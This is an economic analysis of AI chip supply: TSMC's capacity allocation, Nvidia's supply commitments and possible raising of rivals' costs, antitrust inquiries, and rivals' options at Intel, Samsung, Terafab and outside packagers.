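The capacity model from earlier gives a rough idea of what predictable orders are worth to the foundry. With the same wafer price of 100 and the same costs, a customer that always orders 100 wafers gives the foundry a profit of 40 on each, or 4,000 in total. If another customer also ordered 100 on average, but its orders could be anywhere from 50 to 150, the foundry would still build capacity for 100. It would sell only 87.5 wafers on average and earn 3,000. The second customer would have to pay about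 11% more per wafer to be as profitable as the first.

This difference would matter much more in a slump than in a boom, when TSMC can fill every production line. If AI customers cut their orders, the value of TSMC's alternative to serving Apple might fall from 70 to 40 in the bargaining example. Phone sales would be largely unaffected, so a deal with Apple would still be worth 100. Apple's share would rise from 25 to 40, even though its own alternatives had not improved.

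TSMC therefore has a reason to treat Apple well now, even though it could get away with treating Apple worse. But Apple alone could not make up for a serious fall in AI demand. If high-performance computing revenue dropped by a third, Apple would have to more than double its purchases to fill the gap.

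## How does better access to a foundry become an advantage over rival chip designers?

Nvidia can pay more for TSMC's capacity than most of its competitors and still profit from every chip. Paying more gives it an advantage over them only if it can then sell more or better chips, sell them sooner, or leave competitors with higher costs or less supply. Nvidia's results for 2026 clearly show the value of extra supply. The other effects are smaller, or hard to separate from Nvidia's own growth.

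### More chips to sell

Nvidia's data-center revenue was $164.3 billion in the first half of fiscal year 2027, which ends in January 2027, and $107.6 billion in the third quarter. The company forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the fourth quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If data centers keep their 93% share of revenue, they will bring in about $393 billion over the year. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to need 780,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, which works out to roughly $500,000 of data-center revenue per wafer.

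At that rate, another 10,000 wafers would be worth about $5 billion. The figure is probably lower, because the revenue includes networking equipment, and Nvidia would also have to find logic wafers and memory for the extra processors. Still, more supply is worth far more to Nvidia than a lower price. A 10% discount from TSMC would have saved it about 1% of its 2025 revenue, while 10% more chips could add close to 10% to revenue when customers are waiting for them.

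Extra sales also help pay for later products. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, or 7.4% of its revenue. A competitor with a tenth of Nvidia's sales would have to spend 74% of its revenue to spend the same amount.

But reserved capacity is only an advantage if the designer can sell the chips. When new US export rules blocked sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations.

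### Better chips when electricity is limited

Many data centers have a fixed supply of electricity, so their owners want as much computing as possible from each megawatt. Suppose 60% of a site's power goes to its processors, and a new process cuts their power by 18% at the same speed, about what TSMC promises for A16. The same computing then needs only 89.2% of the electricity, so the site can run about 12% more of it:

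gain = 1 / (1 − s·r) − 1 = 1 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.18) − 1 ≈ 12%

where s is the processors' share of the site's power and r the reduction in their power.

This assumes the other 40%, which goes to cooling, networking and so on, grows in line with the computing. If it didn't grow, the gain would be 22%. The owner also needs the money and floor space for more processors, and enough work to keep them busy. TSMC's promised saving also has to hold for a large AI chip.

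Chip design has recently brought larger gains. By Nvidia's published specifications, the Hopper-generation H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts. Blackwell's B200 performs 2,250 trillion at 1,000 watts. Both chips come from the 5-nanometer family, yet Blackwell needs 37% less energy per operation. It can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, whereas Hopper's smallest format for this work is 8-bit. Putting these savings into the same formula gives:

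| Change | Less energy per operation | More computing at the site |
|---|---|---|
| New process, same design | 18% | 12% |
| Hopper to Blackwell, both using 16-bit numbers | 37% | 29% |
| Hopper with 8-bit numbers to Blackwell with 4-bit | 69% | 70% |

These are peak figures, and not every AI model works well with 4-bit numbers. Some of Blackwell's gain also came from its slightly improved process and from spreading the work over two dies. Even so, Nvidia's gain from one new generation within the 5-nanometer family was more than twice the gain from a new process in the example.

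A competitor on the older process could also make up for a 12% disadvantage by charging less. Suppose a site earns 100 from its computing and spends 50 on processors. With the newer chips at the same price per unit of computing, it would earn 112 and spend 56, leaving it 6 better off. The competitor could match that by cutting its price from 50 to 44. If its gross margin started at 75%, like Nvidia's, it would fall to about 72%. If it started at 50%, it would fall to 43%, a bigger drop but one the competitor might well be able to bear.

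### Selling chips earlier

A designer that uses a process first keeps the advantage only until its competitors use it too. If they start a year later, and each generation of chips stays on sale for two years, the 12% advantage averages about 6% over the generation.

An early product can win longer-lasting business, because customers design racks, cooling and power supplies around the processors they expect to buy. A new generation can also sell in huge volumes right away. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's new platform, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. A three-month delay would probably have cost Nvidia much less than that, though, because many of those customers would have bought the older Blackwell platform instead.

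There is little evidence so far that early access to a process has helped an AI chip designer. Apple benefited from using new processes first, but Nvidia has usually waited. Tom's Hardware forecasts, based on a press report, that A16 could put Nvidia a full node ahead of its rivals as early as 2028, but AMD will have used N2 well before then.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own products don't improve. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain the economics in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). When competitors' costs rise, they produce less or charge more, which lets the company raise its own price. This strategy can be profitable from the start, as long as the company's price rises by more than its average cost. Selling below cost to drive competitors out, by contrast, requires losing money now and hoping to recover it later.

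One way a chip designer can gain an advantage over rivals is by buying up a scarce input. Suppose designers A and B share 100 units of packaging capacity, and each unit makes one chip. A makes 60 chips and B makes 40, and each chip sells for 200. Each chip taken off the market raises the price of the others by 1.

| Case | A sells | B sells | Price | A's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buys 60 units | 60 | 40 | 200 | 12,000 |
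| A buys 80 and leaves 20 idle | 60 | 20 | 220 | 13,200 |
| A buys 80 and uses them all | 80 | 20 | 200 | 16,000 |

B loses the extra 20 units whether A uses them or leaves them idle. Leaving them idle earns A another 1,200, so buying them is then profitable only if they cost less than 60 each. Using them earns A another 4,000, so it could pay up to 200 each, ignoring its other costs. A designer with customers waiting would therefore rather use scarce capacity than hoard it.

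It is hard to prove that a designer is deliberately shutting out competitors, because a company that simply wants to grow would probably buy the same capacity as one that also wants to hurt its rivals. Idle capacity, exclusive contracts or unusually high payments would be better evidence of intent than a large market share.

The strategy needs several conditions, and Nvidia meets some of them:

| Condition | Nvidia in 2026 |
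|---|---|
| Competitors can't easily replace the input | Largely true of CoWoS and high-bandwidth memory |
| The purchases take supply from competitors | Likely for existing capacity, unclear for new capacity |
| The buyer's price rises by more than its average cost | Unknown |
| Suppliers will sell that much to one customer | Doubtful for TSMC, which bargains better with several strong customers |

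Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures supplier concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, which a single company with a 90% share would produce, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores 4,174.

Akimitsu argues that the main danger from such a bottleneck is losing access to the input, because a higher price barely changes the cost of the final product. This argument fits logic wafers better than memory, because Epoch AI estimates that the HBM in a B200 costs over three times as much as its processor dies. Nvidia can absorb a doubling of memory prices more easily than a competitor with lower margins can, but a competitor that can't get the memory at all has no product to sell.

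### Do Nvidia's purchases match its own demand?

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers grew nearly eightfold in a year, while its revenue doubled. The commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to company figures reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, and $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) then reported an increase from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months. The latest figure, $390 billion in total commitments, comes from Shilov's headline, which doesn't specify what they cover. It appears to include only commitments to suppliers, because the article gives a figure of $540 billion for suppliers and customers combined.

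| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue that quarter | Commitments ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

Apple's manufacturing commitments look small in comparison. Kundojjala and colleagues put them at $71 billion in 2022.

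Nvidia is evidently reserving supply much further ahead than before, but it could plausibly use it all. Its fourth-quarter forecast, at a gross margin of about 75%, implies costs of around $33 billion, or $130 billion a year. At that rate, the $390 billion of commitments would last three years. As of July, nearly all of the commitments were due by January 2029. If that is still true, Nvidia would have to use about a third more supply per year than it does now, which is much slower growth than it has had recently.

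The near-term figures look more like stockpiling. In July, Nvidia had committed to $92 billion of purchases over the following six months, but its costs for that period will probably be about $62 billion. Part of the difference is normal, since a fast-growing company has to buy wafers and memory months before it ships products. Some of the money may also pay for factories that will make later products.

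The filing describes the commitments as mainly for "memory and manufacturing facilities", but doesn't give TSMC's share. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places final orders. But memory makers may reserve supply for Nvidia even if it cancels later, and competitors can't use that supply in the meantime. The amounts are large enough to matter, given that the entire high-bandwidth memory market was worth $35 billion in 2025, according to a Micron estimate cited by Epoch AI.

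Nvidia's purchases can also increase total supply. On November 17, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of package substrates, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production is due to begin in the second half of 2027, with the full increase in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia is also working with the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL to expand their capacity. If these suppliers wouldn't have built the extra capacity otherwise, competitors lose little when Nvidia takes it. They would lose more if the expansion used up scarce equipment or materials.

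In the same announcement, Nvidia's head of operations, Debora Shoquist, called the company's supply chain "a strategic advantage". That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that Nvidia intends to deprive competitors of supply. The size of the commitments fits an ordinary plan to meet demand, although the commitments may still leave competitors with less supply.

Nvidia's filing describes a much more clearly exclusive deal for another scarce resource, data-center sites with electricity. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a campus in Ohio that will supply about 4.25 gigawatts. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases. Economists who write about raising rivals' costs often cite the aluminum maker Alcoa, which once signed contracts that barred power companies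 from supplying other aluminum producers.

The Ohio agreement is narrower than Alcoa's contracts, because it covers one campus and leaves the developer, SB Energy, free to host other chips elsewhere. The agreement may also add to the supply of sites. Nvidia says AI developers often lack the credit rating to finance data centers, so the campus might not have gone ahead without Nvidia's guarantee. But no other chip designer will be able to sell much to this site for two decades, however good its chips are.

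### What competition authorities have examined

Several authorities have asked about the supply of AI chips, but none is publicly known to have ruled on preferential access to TSMC's capacity. Nvidia says in its filing that Chinese, South Korean, British, American and EU competition regulators have asked about its "efforts to allocate supply". That phrase most naturally refers to how Nvidia divides its GPUs among customers, not how TSMC divides wafers among chip designers. The regulators also asked about Nvidia's agreements with suppliers, which could bring TSMC into the inquiries.

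The authorities' publications mostly deal with other parts of the industry. Akimitsu notes that the UK's main review covers foundation models, the large AI models behind many products, and considers computing power only as a barrier to entry. A 2025 US Federal Trade Commission study looked at partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including how they affect access to computing.

In its 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority listed supply restrictions and discriminatory treatment among the possible risks from chip suppliers, but it didn't find that any company had broken the law. The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a company whose software shares out work among GPUs. In December 2024, it found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-center GPUs but approved the deal without conditions.

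Of these jurisdictions, only China has published a finding that Nvidia treated buyers unfairly, and that finding is still preliminary. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator announced in a brief notice that Nvidia had violated those conditions. Nvidia says the finding concerns the weaker chips it sold in China to comply with US export rules. The case is therefore about discrimination among Nvidia's customers, not Nvidia's access to TSMC.

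US investigators have not published their findings. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reports that a years-long Justice Department investigation into Nvidia's broader practices is continuing. Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, relays the news site's report that three of the department's cases could involve Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation.

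*Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the department is asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would affect competitors. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the department is also examining whether Nvidia structured a $17 billion license agreement with the chip start-up Groq to avoid antitrust rules. Groq's first chips used neither HBM nor CoWoS, so Nvidia couldn't have held the company back by buying up the supply of either.

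Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain because they are abroad or controlled by governments. Antitrust law may be unable to break up TSMC's hold on packaging, but American and European authorities can still investigate an exclusive contract or a hoarding strategy by Nvidia, even if the factory is in Taiwan.

### AMD's gains on Intel

AMD's recovery against Intel is the best example of a designer gaining customers after moving to a better process. In August 2019, AMD launched server processors made on TSMC's 7-nanometer process. Intel's next process had been long delayed, so it was still selling 14-nanometer server chips and didn't release mainstream 10-nanometer ones until April 2021. AMD's share of servers using x86 processors rose from about 3% at the end of 2018 to 7% two years later and 23% at the end of 2023, according to Mercury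 Research, which tracks processor sales.

TSMC's process was only part of the reason AMD gained on Intel. AMD had introduced a much better core design in 2017, on an older process from GlobalFoundries. Its 2019 server processor combined up to eight small 7-nanometer dies with a separate die made on an older process. This design kept yields high and gave AMD up to 64 cores, while Intel's mainstream server chips had at most 28. Intel was also short of 14-nanometer capacity for much of 2018–2020, so some customers may have bought from AMD because Intel couldn't deliver.

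AMD's advantage was especially useful because its processors run the same x86 software as Intel's, so a data-center owner could switch suppliers without rewriting its programs. AMD's share still grew slowly, because companies test a new server platform thoroughly before they rely on it.

### Nvidia's success on older processes

Nvidia has done well with less advanced processes than its competitor's. For its 2020 gaming chips, it chose Samsung's 8-nanometer process, an improved version of Samsung's 10-nanometer technology, while AMD used TSMC's 7-nanometer process. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080 needed about 320 watts, while AMD's Radeon RX 6800 XT needed 300 and was roughly as fast in conventional games. Jon Peddie Research estimated that Nvidia still kept around four fifths of the desktop graphics card market.

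Gamers may still have cared about the manufacturing process, but cryptocurrency miners and the pandemic had made graphics cards scarce, so people often bought whatever they could find. AMD had to divide its 7-nanometer wafers among graphics cards, PC and server processors, and chips for the new PlayStation and Xbox. Nvidia could use Samsung's capacity for its gaming cards and TSMC's for its data-center chips. This suggests that having enough chips can matter more than having the best process. But Nvidia returned to TSMC for its next generation of gaming cards in 2022, so it presumably saw some benefit in a better process.

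The same happened in AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, which belong to the 5-nanometer family, while AMD's MI350 series and Google's TPU v7 use 3-nanometer processes. AMD launched the MI350 series in June 2025, but Nvidia still more than doubled its data-center revenue in the year to October 2026, mostly with Blackwell.

AMD's newer process didn't give it a clear lead in speed per watt either. By the companies' specifications, AMD's MI350X performs about 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, almost the same as Nvidia's Blackwell B200. The 3-nanometer process may have helped AMD catch up with Nvidia's design. AMD's chip also has more memory, 288 gigabytes to the B200's 192, which is useful for large models but doesn't depend mainly on the process.

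### Software, networking and memory

An earlier comparison involves chips made on more similar processes. AMD's MI300X, launched in December 2023, and Nvidia's H100 both used 5-nanometer-class processes for their main computing dies. AMD's chip had a higher peak speed and more than twice the memory. But AMD sold a little over $5 billion of AI accelerators in 2024, while Nvidia's data-center revenue was $115 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The process can't explain much of this difference. AMD's late start and smaller supply explain some of it.

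Software is probably the most important other reason. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2007, and developers have since built a huge number of tools and libraries on it. A customer that moves to AMD has to adapt its programs and check that they still run well. That work can easily outweigh the benefit of a 12% gain in computing. AMD did not face this barrier when it competed with Intel in servers.

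Nvidia also sells more of the equipment around the processor. Its purchase of Mellanox gave it networking products that link thousands of GPUs. Its largest Blackwell systems connect 72 GPUs in one rack so closely that they can work almost like a single processor, while AMD's MI350 systems typically connect eight this way. For very large models, faster communication between chips can matter more than faster chips, because processors otherwise spend time waiting for data from each other.

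The advantage from memory supply is harder to separate from foundry access. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used an even larger share of the world's HBM in 2025 than of CoWoS capacity. Nvidia bought that memory from other suppliers, so any advantage it gained from the memory didn't come from influence over TSMC. But a finished chip needs both memory and packaging, so access to each makes the other more useful.

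Nvidia already dominated AI training before packaging and memory became scarce in 2023, which suggests that software and chip design created its lead. Its customers' orders then gave it the money and credible forecasts to secure more capacity, so its strong position at TSMC is at least partly a result of its success. Since then, the shortage has probably helped protect Nvidia's lead by limiting how quickly competitors could increase production.

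Better foundry access helps Nvidia more against Google and Amazon than against most of its other competitors. Both companies write software for their own AI chips and can use those chips in their own data centers, so Nvidia's CUDA software is less of an obstacle for them. Their software can't solve a wafer shortage, however, and Amazon has reportedly had difficulty getting enough 3-nanometer wafers for Trainium3.

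## By what routes can rivals catch up?

Nvidia's competitors can try to get more wafers and packaging from TSMC, or they can hire other manufacturers to do some of the work. Up to December 2026, they had made most of their progress at TSMC. Other manufacturers had won a few contracts and attracted a lot of interest, but the largest projects were still years from full production.

### More supply from TSMC

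AMD was early on N2, which shows that a smaller customer can be early on a new process. AMD also needed buyers large enough to justify a lot of capacity. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's AI processors over several years, and Meta made an agreement of the same size in February 2026. If each processor uses 2–3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, each deal would cover 2–3 million processors.

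These deals help AMD at TSMC because TSMC can check that the buyers are building data centers. The deals were also expensive. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing if the project meets its targets. AMD's main obstacle is getting the high-bandwidth memory and packaging it needs to make use of N2 wafers, since Nvidia has reserved a lot of both.

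Google has increased its volume by letting other companies use its TPUs on a large scale. In October 2025, the AI developer Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of them. Google also works with two design partners, Broadcom and MediaTek. It can make them compete on price, but both have the chips made at TSMC, so the second partner doesn't give Google a second source of wafers.

Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna, has reportedly obtained more 3-nanometer capacity by taping out more designs, though still less than Amazon wants. Amazon's AI chips also compete for wafers with other products, including its own server processors. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had trouble getting enough TSMC capacity for their server processors, 快科技 reported in November.

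How TSMC divides its capacity between types of chip is partly negotiable. On the company's July call, Wei said it was working with customers to balance the supply of CPUs (general-purpose processors), GPUs and "XPUs", a common name for custom AI chips. Because all three use the same leading-edge processes, a cloud company may have to choose between more AI chips and the CPUs needed to run alongside them.

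### Why TSMC listens to Nvidia's customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Nvidia's processors and also design their own. Their spending pays for a large part of Nvidia's orders, and TSMC relies on their plans to check its forecasts. If TSMC neglected the chips they design, it would offend the companies whose money supports much of its AI business.

TSMC may also earn more from a cloud company's budget when the company shifts spending from Nvidia processors to its own chips. If the company spends $1,000 on Nvidia processors and Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, production costs are $250. TSMC receives about $90 of that, based on the roughly 36% share estimated earlier. If the company instead spends $1,000 on its own chips through a partner with a 50% margin, production costs are $500, and the same share gives TSMC about $180.

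This makes little difference while TSMC can sell everything it makes. It would matter more if cloud budgets, rather than wafer supply, limited sales. TSMC would then have a good reason to want custom chips to succeed.

The cloud companies can't push this too far, because they still need Nvidia's processors for customers whose software runs on them. A wafer that TSMC moves from Nvidia to Amazon could leave Amazon with more Trainium chips and fewer GPUs. Amazon might still welcome the exchange, since it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on its own chips, but only if it has enough work that Trainium can do.

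### What it takes to switch foundries

A designer that moves to another foundry starts with a new process design kit (PDK). Intel released version 0.9 of its 14A kit in November 2026. *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (Killian, 2026) explains that Intel has checked the kit's rules and models against test chips, so customers can start complex commercial designs before version 1.0 arrives.

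Engineers next have to redesign the chip for the new process. The description of what the chip does can mostly stay the same, but they have to produce a new layout and check its timing again. Memory blocks and high-speed links need the most care because their behavior depends closely on the transistors. Licensed circuits may not exist yet for the new process, so the designer may have to wait for a supplier or pay one to develop them. On Intel's 18A and 14A, a designer coming from most TSMC processes also has to learn to use backside power.

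The designer then makes test chips. Each round takes at least three months to manufacture, plus time to measure the results and correct the design. After that, the designer qualifies the finished product. A standard reliability test runs chips hot and at raised voltage for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and data-center customers also do their own tests. Finally, the foundry improves the yield on that product.

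For the largest designers, the cost of moving a design to a second foundry is a smaller problem than the time it takes. If the move costs $1 billion and each extra AI processor earns $20,000 in gross profit, the designer recovers the cost after selling 50,000 extra processors. A designer that earns $10 per chip would need to sell 100 million extra chips. Smaller designers may therefore be unable to afford a second foundry even when the first is short of capacity.

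Wei gave his estimate of about five years when an analyst asked him in July about competition from Samsung and Intel. He said choosing a foundry is unlike buying milk, because a shopper who doesn't like one store's milk can go to the next.

Wei has an obvious interest in making a switch sound slow. It reassures investors, and it might discourage customers from trying. Past switches suggest that five years is possible but longer than many designers have needed:

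| Switch | What the dates show |
|---|---|
| Apple's main phone processor, Samsung to TSMC | About three and a half years from the first dinner in late 2010 to volume shipments in June 2014 |
| Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, Samsung to TSMC | Samsung version announced in November 2021, improved TSMC version in May 2022 |
| Nvidia's gaming GPUs, Samsung to TSMC | Samsung generation in 2020, TSMC generation in 2022 |
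| Google's phone processor, Samsung to TSMC | Last Samsung generation in 2024, first TSMC generation in 2025 |

Only the Apple case covers the whole process. The others show the time between products, and the engineers must have started well before the earlier product went on sale. Still, Qualcomm's case shows that a designer with enough staff can prepare much the same chip for two foundries at nearly the same time. Qualcomm and Nvidia also knew TSMC well already. Morris Chang said that customers start working with a foundry about two years before volume delivery, which is probably a better guide for an experienced designer and a nearly finished process.

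However, all four switches were toward TSMC. Moving from TSMC to a foundry with a weaker record could take longer, particularly if that foundry also has to finish the process and build the capacity. Intel's experience fits Wei's estimate better. It launched its current foundry business in 2021 and announced the first outside customer for 18A in November 2026.

### Intel

That customer, still unnamed, will use the 18A-P version, which has been in risk production since June. According to Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, Intel has not disclosed the size of the order or the expected revenue. 권 (2026), in *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"*, expects Intel to run the process in earnest from 2027. Intel will use it first for its own products, by the end of 2026 if it keeps to the plan that 박 (2026) describes in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*

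At the same event, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said that 18A's yield had reached 70%. Rojas notes that Tan didn't say how Intel measured it. If he meant the share of working dies of about 1 square centimeter, the simple yield model gives a defect density of 0.36 per square centimeter. An AI die of 8 square centimeters would then yield about 6% if every part had to work, or 26% if one of its eight blocks could be faulty. That defect density would be good enough for laptop processors but would make large AI dies expensive. If 70% referred to a much larger die, the defect density would be far lower.

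Intel's costs are falling too. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports progress in the factories but unfinished work on programs for outside customers. Intel's foundry business had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 58% from a year earlier (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). That is about a seventh of TSMC's revenue, and it includes what Intel's other divisions pay for their own chips.

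For the same reason, Intel's rank among foundries can be misleading. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC warns of Intel Foundry's growing prowess* (2026) put Intel second in the world at the end of 2025, with quarterly revenue of $4.5 billion, ahead of an estimated $3.4 billion for Samsung. But Intel's foundry mainly serves Intel, so its size shows that it can run large factories but is much weaker evidence of how well it can serve a designer such as AMD or Google.

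Demand for Intel's own processors makes it harder for Intel to find room for foundry customers. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* that Tan was "disappointed" in October that Intel couldn't meet demand. Tan cited yield and slow production on the older Intel 3 process, a shortage of package substrates, and an explosion that killed two workers and shut a factory in Israel. These problems mostly affect products that don't use 18A, but Intel has to divide its engineers and money between solving them and helping new foundry customers.

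Intel raised $20 billion by selling shares in August and is spending it on manufacturing. Shilov reports that some foundry customers are also considering buying shares or prepaying. Prepaying would be the stronger commitment, because buying shares doesn't oblige a customer to order wafers.

Far more companies are interested in 14A than have signed up to use it. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm …* (2026) lists eight that have reportedly begun to assess the process. A company can evaluate a process with a small team and a few test chips, and can drop it at little expense. Intel plans volume production in 2028. A designer that starts serious work with the November 2026 design kit and needs two to three years would have a product between late 2028 and late 2029.

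Nvidia is also on that list and agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel. If 14A succeeds, Nvidia could use it too. A new foundry would give every designer more supply and a better bargaining position, but it would help AMD, Google or Amazon catch up only if they gained more from it than Nvidia did.

### Samsung and Terafab

Samsung has the largest publicly known contract of this kind. In July 2025, it announced an order worth $16.5 billion that runs to the end of 2033, and Elon Musk identified the customer as Tesla. Samsung is to make Tesla's AI6 chip at a new fab in Taylor, Texas. Tesla also planned to have both Samsung and TSMC make its earlier AI5 chip. In November 2025, Musk expected high-volume production of AI5 in 2027 and of AI6 in about mid-2028.

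Spread evenly, the contract is worth about $2 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Nvidia spent at TSMC in 2025. Musk has said Tesla could end up buying much more. Tesla uses the chips mainly in its own cars and robots, so the order doesn't directly threaten Nvidia's sales to cloud companies. The order could help other designers, because Samsung would improve its process by making Tesla's wafers, much as TSMC did with Apple's.

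Samsung's main problem is its record. Qualcomm, Nvidia and Google all moved important chips from Samsung to TSMC between 2022 and 2025. But Samsung has kept some AI work. At GTC in March 2026, Jensen Huang said that Samsung was manufacturing the inference chip Nvidia had obtained through its deal with Groq, so Samsung is already adding to Nvidia's supply.

Under Musk's more ambitious Terafab plan, Tesla and SpaceX would build their own chip factory, with an eventual output far larger than their current needs. Intel said in April 2026 that it was joining the project, and Musk has said he plans to use its 14A process. A proven Intel process would save Terafab from developing its own, but 14A won't reach volume production before 2028.

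Asked about Terafab on TSMC's April call, Wei said that Intel and Tesla are both customers and competitors of TSMC. He called Intel "formidable" and repeated that there are "no shortcuts". His estimate that a fab takes three to five years to build and ramp up is easier to check than his estimate that switching foundries takes five, because TSMC's own fabs follow roughly the same schedule. Even if construction began at the end of 2026, Terafab would be unlikely to reach full production before the end of 2029. Nobody outside Tesla and SpaceX is known to have ordered chips from it.

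### Packaging outside TSMC

Moving packaging to another company is easier than moving a whole chip, because the designer can keep its TSMC dies. CoWoS also divides naturally into two stages. The packager first attaches the dies to the interposer ("chip on wafer") and then mounts the result on a substrate ("on substrate"). TSMC has long outsourced some of the second stage to companies such as Taiwan's ASE and its subsidiary SPIL. The first stage is harder, because a misaligned connection can ruin several expensive dies and memory stacks.

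These companies are now taking on more of the packaging process. AMD is reported to rely mainly on outside packaging for its Venice server processor, and Nvidia is working with SPIL and the American company Amkor. Amkor is also building a $7 billion packaging site in Arizona, with production planned for early 2028. Until Arizona has enough advanced packaging capacity, AI chips made in TSMC's fab there have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. The benefit to Nvidia's competitors again depends on how much of the new capacity Nvidia reserves.

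Intel offers a different method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). It places small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges of neighboring dies, and needs no large interposer, which makes it attractive for very large packages. Shilov (2026) reports in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that in November Microsoft became the first company to commit to EMIB publicly. The deal covers chips that Microsoft designs for its Azure cloud, but the companies didn't say which ones or when production would start. 박 stresses that the deal is separate from the 18A-P contract.

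Intel already uses EMIB in its own Xeon server processors, so the method works in volume. The obstacle is that EMIB needs advanced substrates with room for the bridges, and Tan said in October that an industry-wide shortage of them was limiting Intel's own output. A designer that turns to EMIB because CoWoS is full may have to wait for substrates instead.

TSMC has been surprisingly friendly toward these competitors. In April, an analyst asked whether it would let Intel package TSMC-made dies. Wei said that more choice for customers would bring TSMC more business, but added, "we don't leave any business on the table". In July, he was more direct and welcomed outside packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

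TSMC stands to gain when Intel or ASE packages chips that would otherwise go unpackaged. Each Blackwell B200, for example, needs about $870 worth of processed wafers by the earlier estimate, and Nvidia has no reason to buy them if it can't get the chip packaged. If Intel or ASE packages it, TSMC loses the packaging fee but still sells the wafers.

This works only when packaging is scarcer than wafers. If TSMC is already selling every 3-nanometer wafer it can make, another company's packaging line can't increase those sales, though it can let TSMC spend less on packaging and more on fabs. Outside packaging also poses a longer-term risk to TSMC, because a designer that learns to combine TSMC's dies with Intel's packaging could later have Intel make one of the dies too. TSMC is developing CoPoS, which uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. In April, it was building a pilot line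 and expected production a couple of years later.

In December 2026, the main alternatives to TSMC stood as follows:

| Alternative | Publicly known customers | State of production | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 18A-P | One, unnamed | Risk production | Little record with outside designs |
| Intel 14A | Planned for Terafab; others evaluating | Volume production planned for 2028 | Unfinished process |
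| Intel EMIB | Microsoft | In volume for Intel's own chips | Shortage of substrates |
| Samsung | Tesla, Nvidia | Some AI chips in production; Tesla's AI6 planned for about 2028 | Past customers moved to TSMC |
| Terafab | Tesla and SpaceX | None known | No factory or experience yet |
| ASE, SPIL and Amkor | AMD, Nvidia | In production, expanding | Difficult early stages of packaging |

### Huawei without TSMC

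Huawei, a Chinese chip designer, fell behind after it lost access to TSMC's advanced processes. In 2019, it was one of TSMC's two largest customers. In October 2020, it released a phone processor made on TSMC's new 5-nanometer process, the same month Apple released its first iPhone with a 5-nanometer processor. By then, US export controls had already cut Huawei off from TSMC. It didn't release another advanced phone processor until August 2023, and that one was made by the Chinese foundry SMIC on a 7-nanometer process.

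SMIC has improved since then, but slowly. When TechInsights examined Huawei's newest phone processor in December 2025, it found that SMIC had made the chip with a process denser than its earlier 7-nanometer one but much less dense than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung. Five years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei was still using a less advanced process than it had in 2020.

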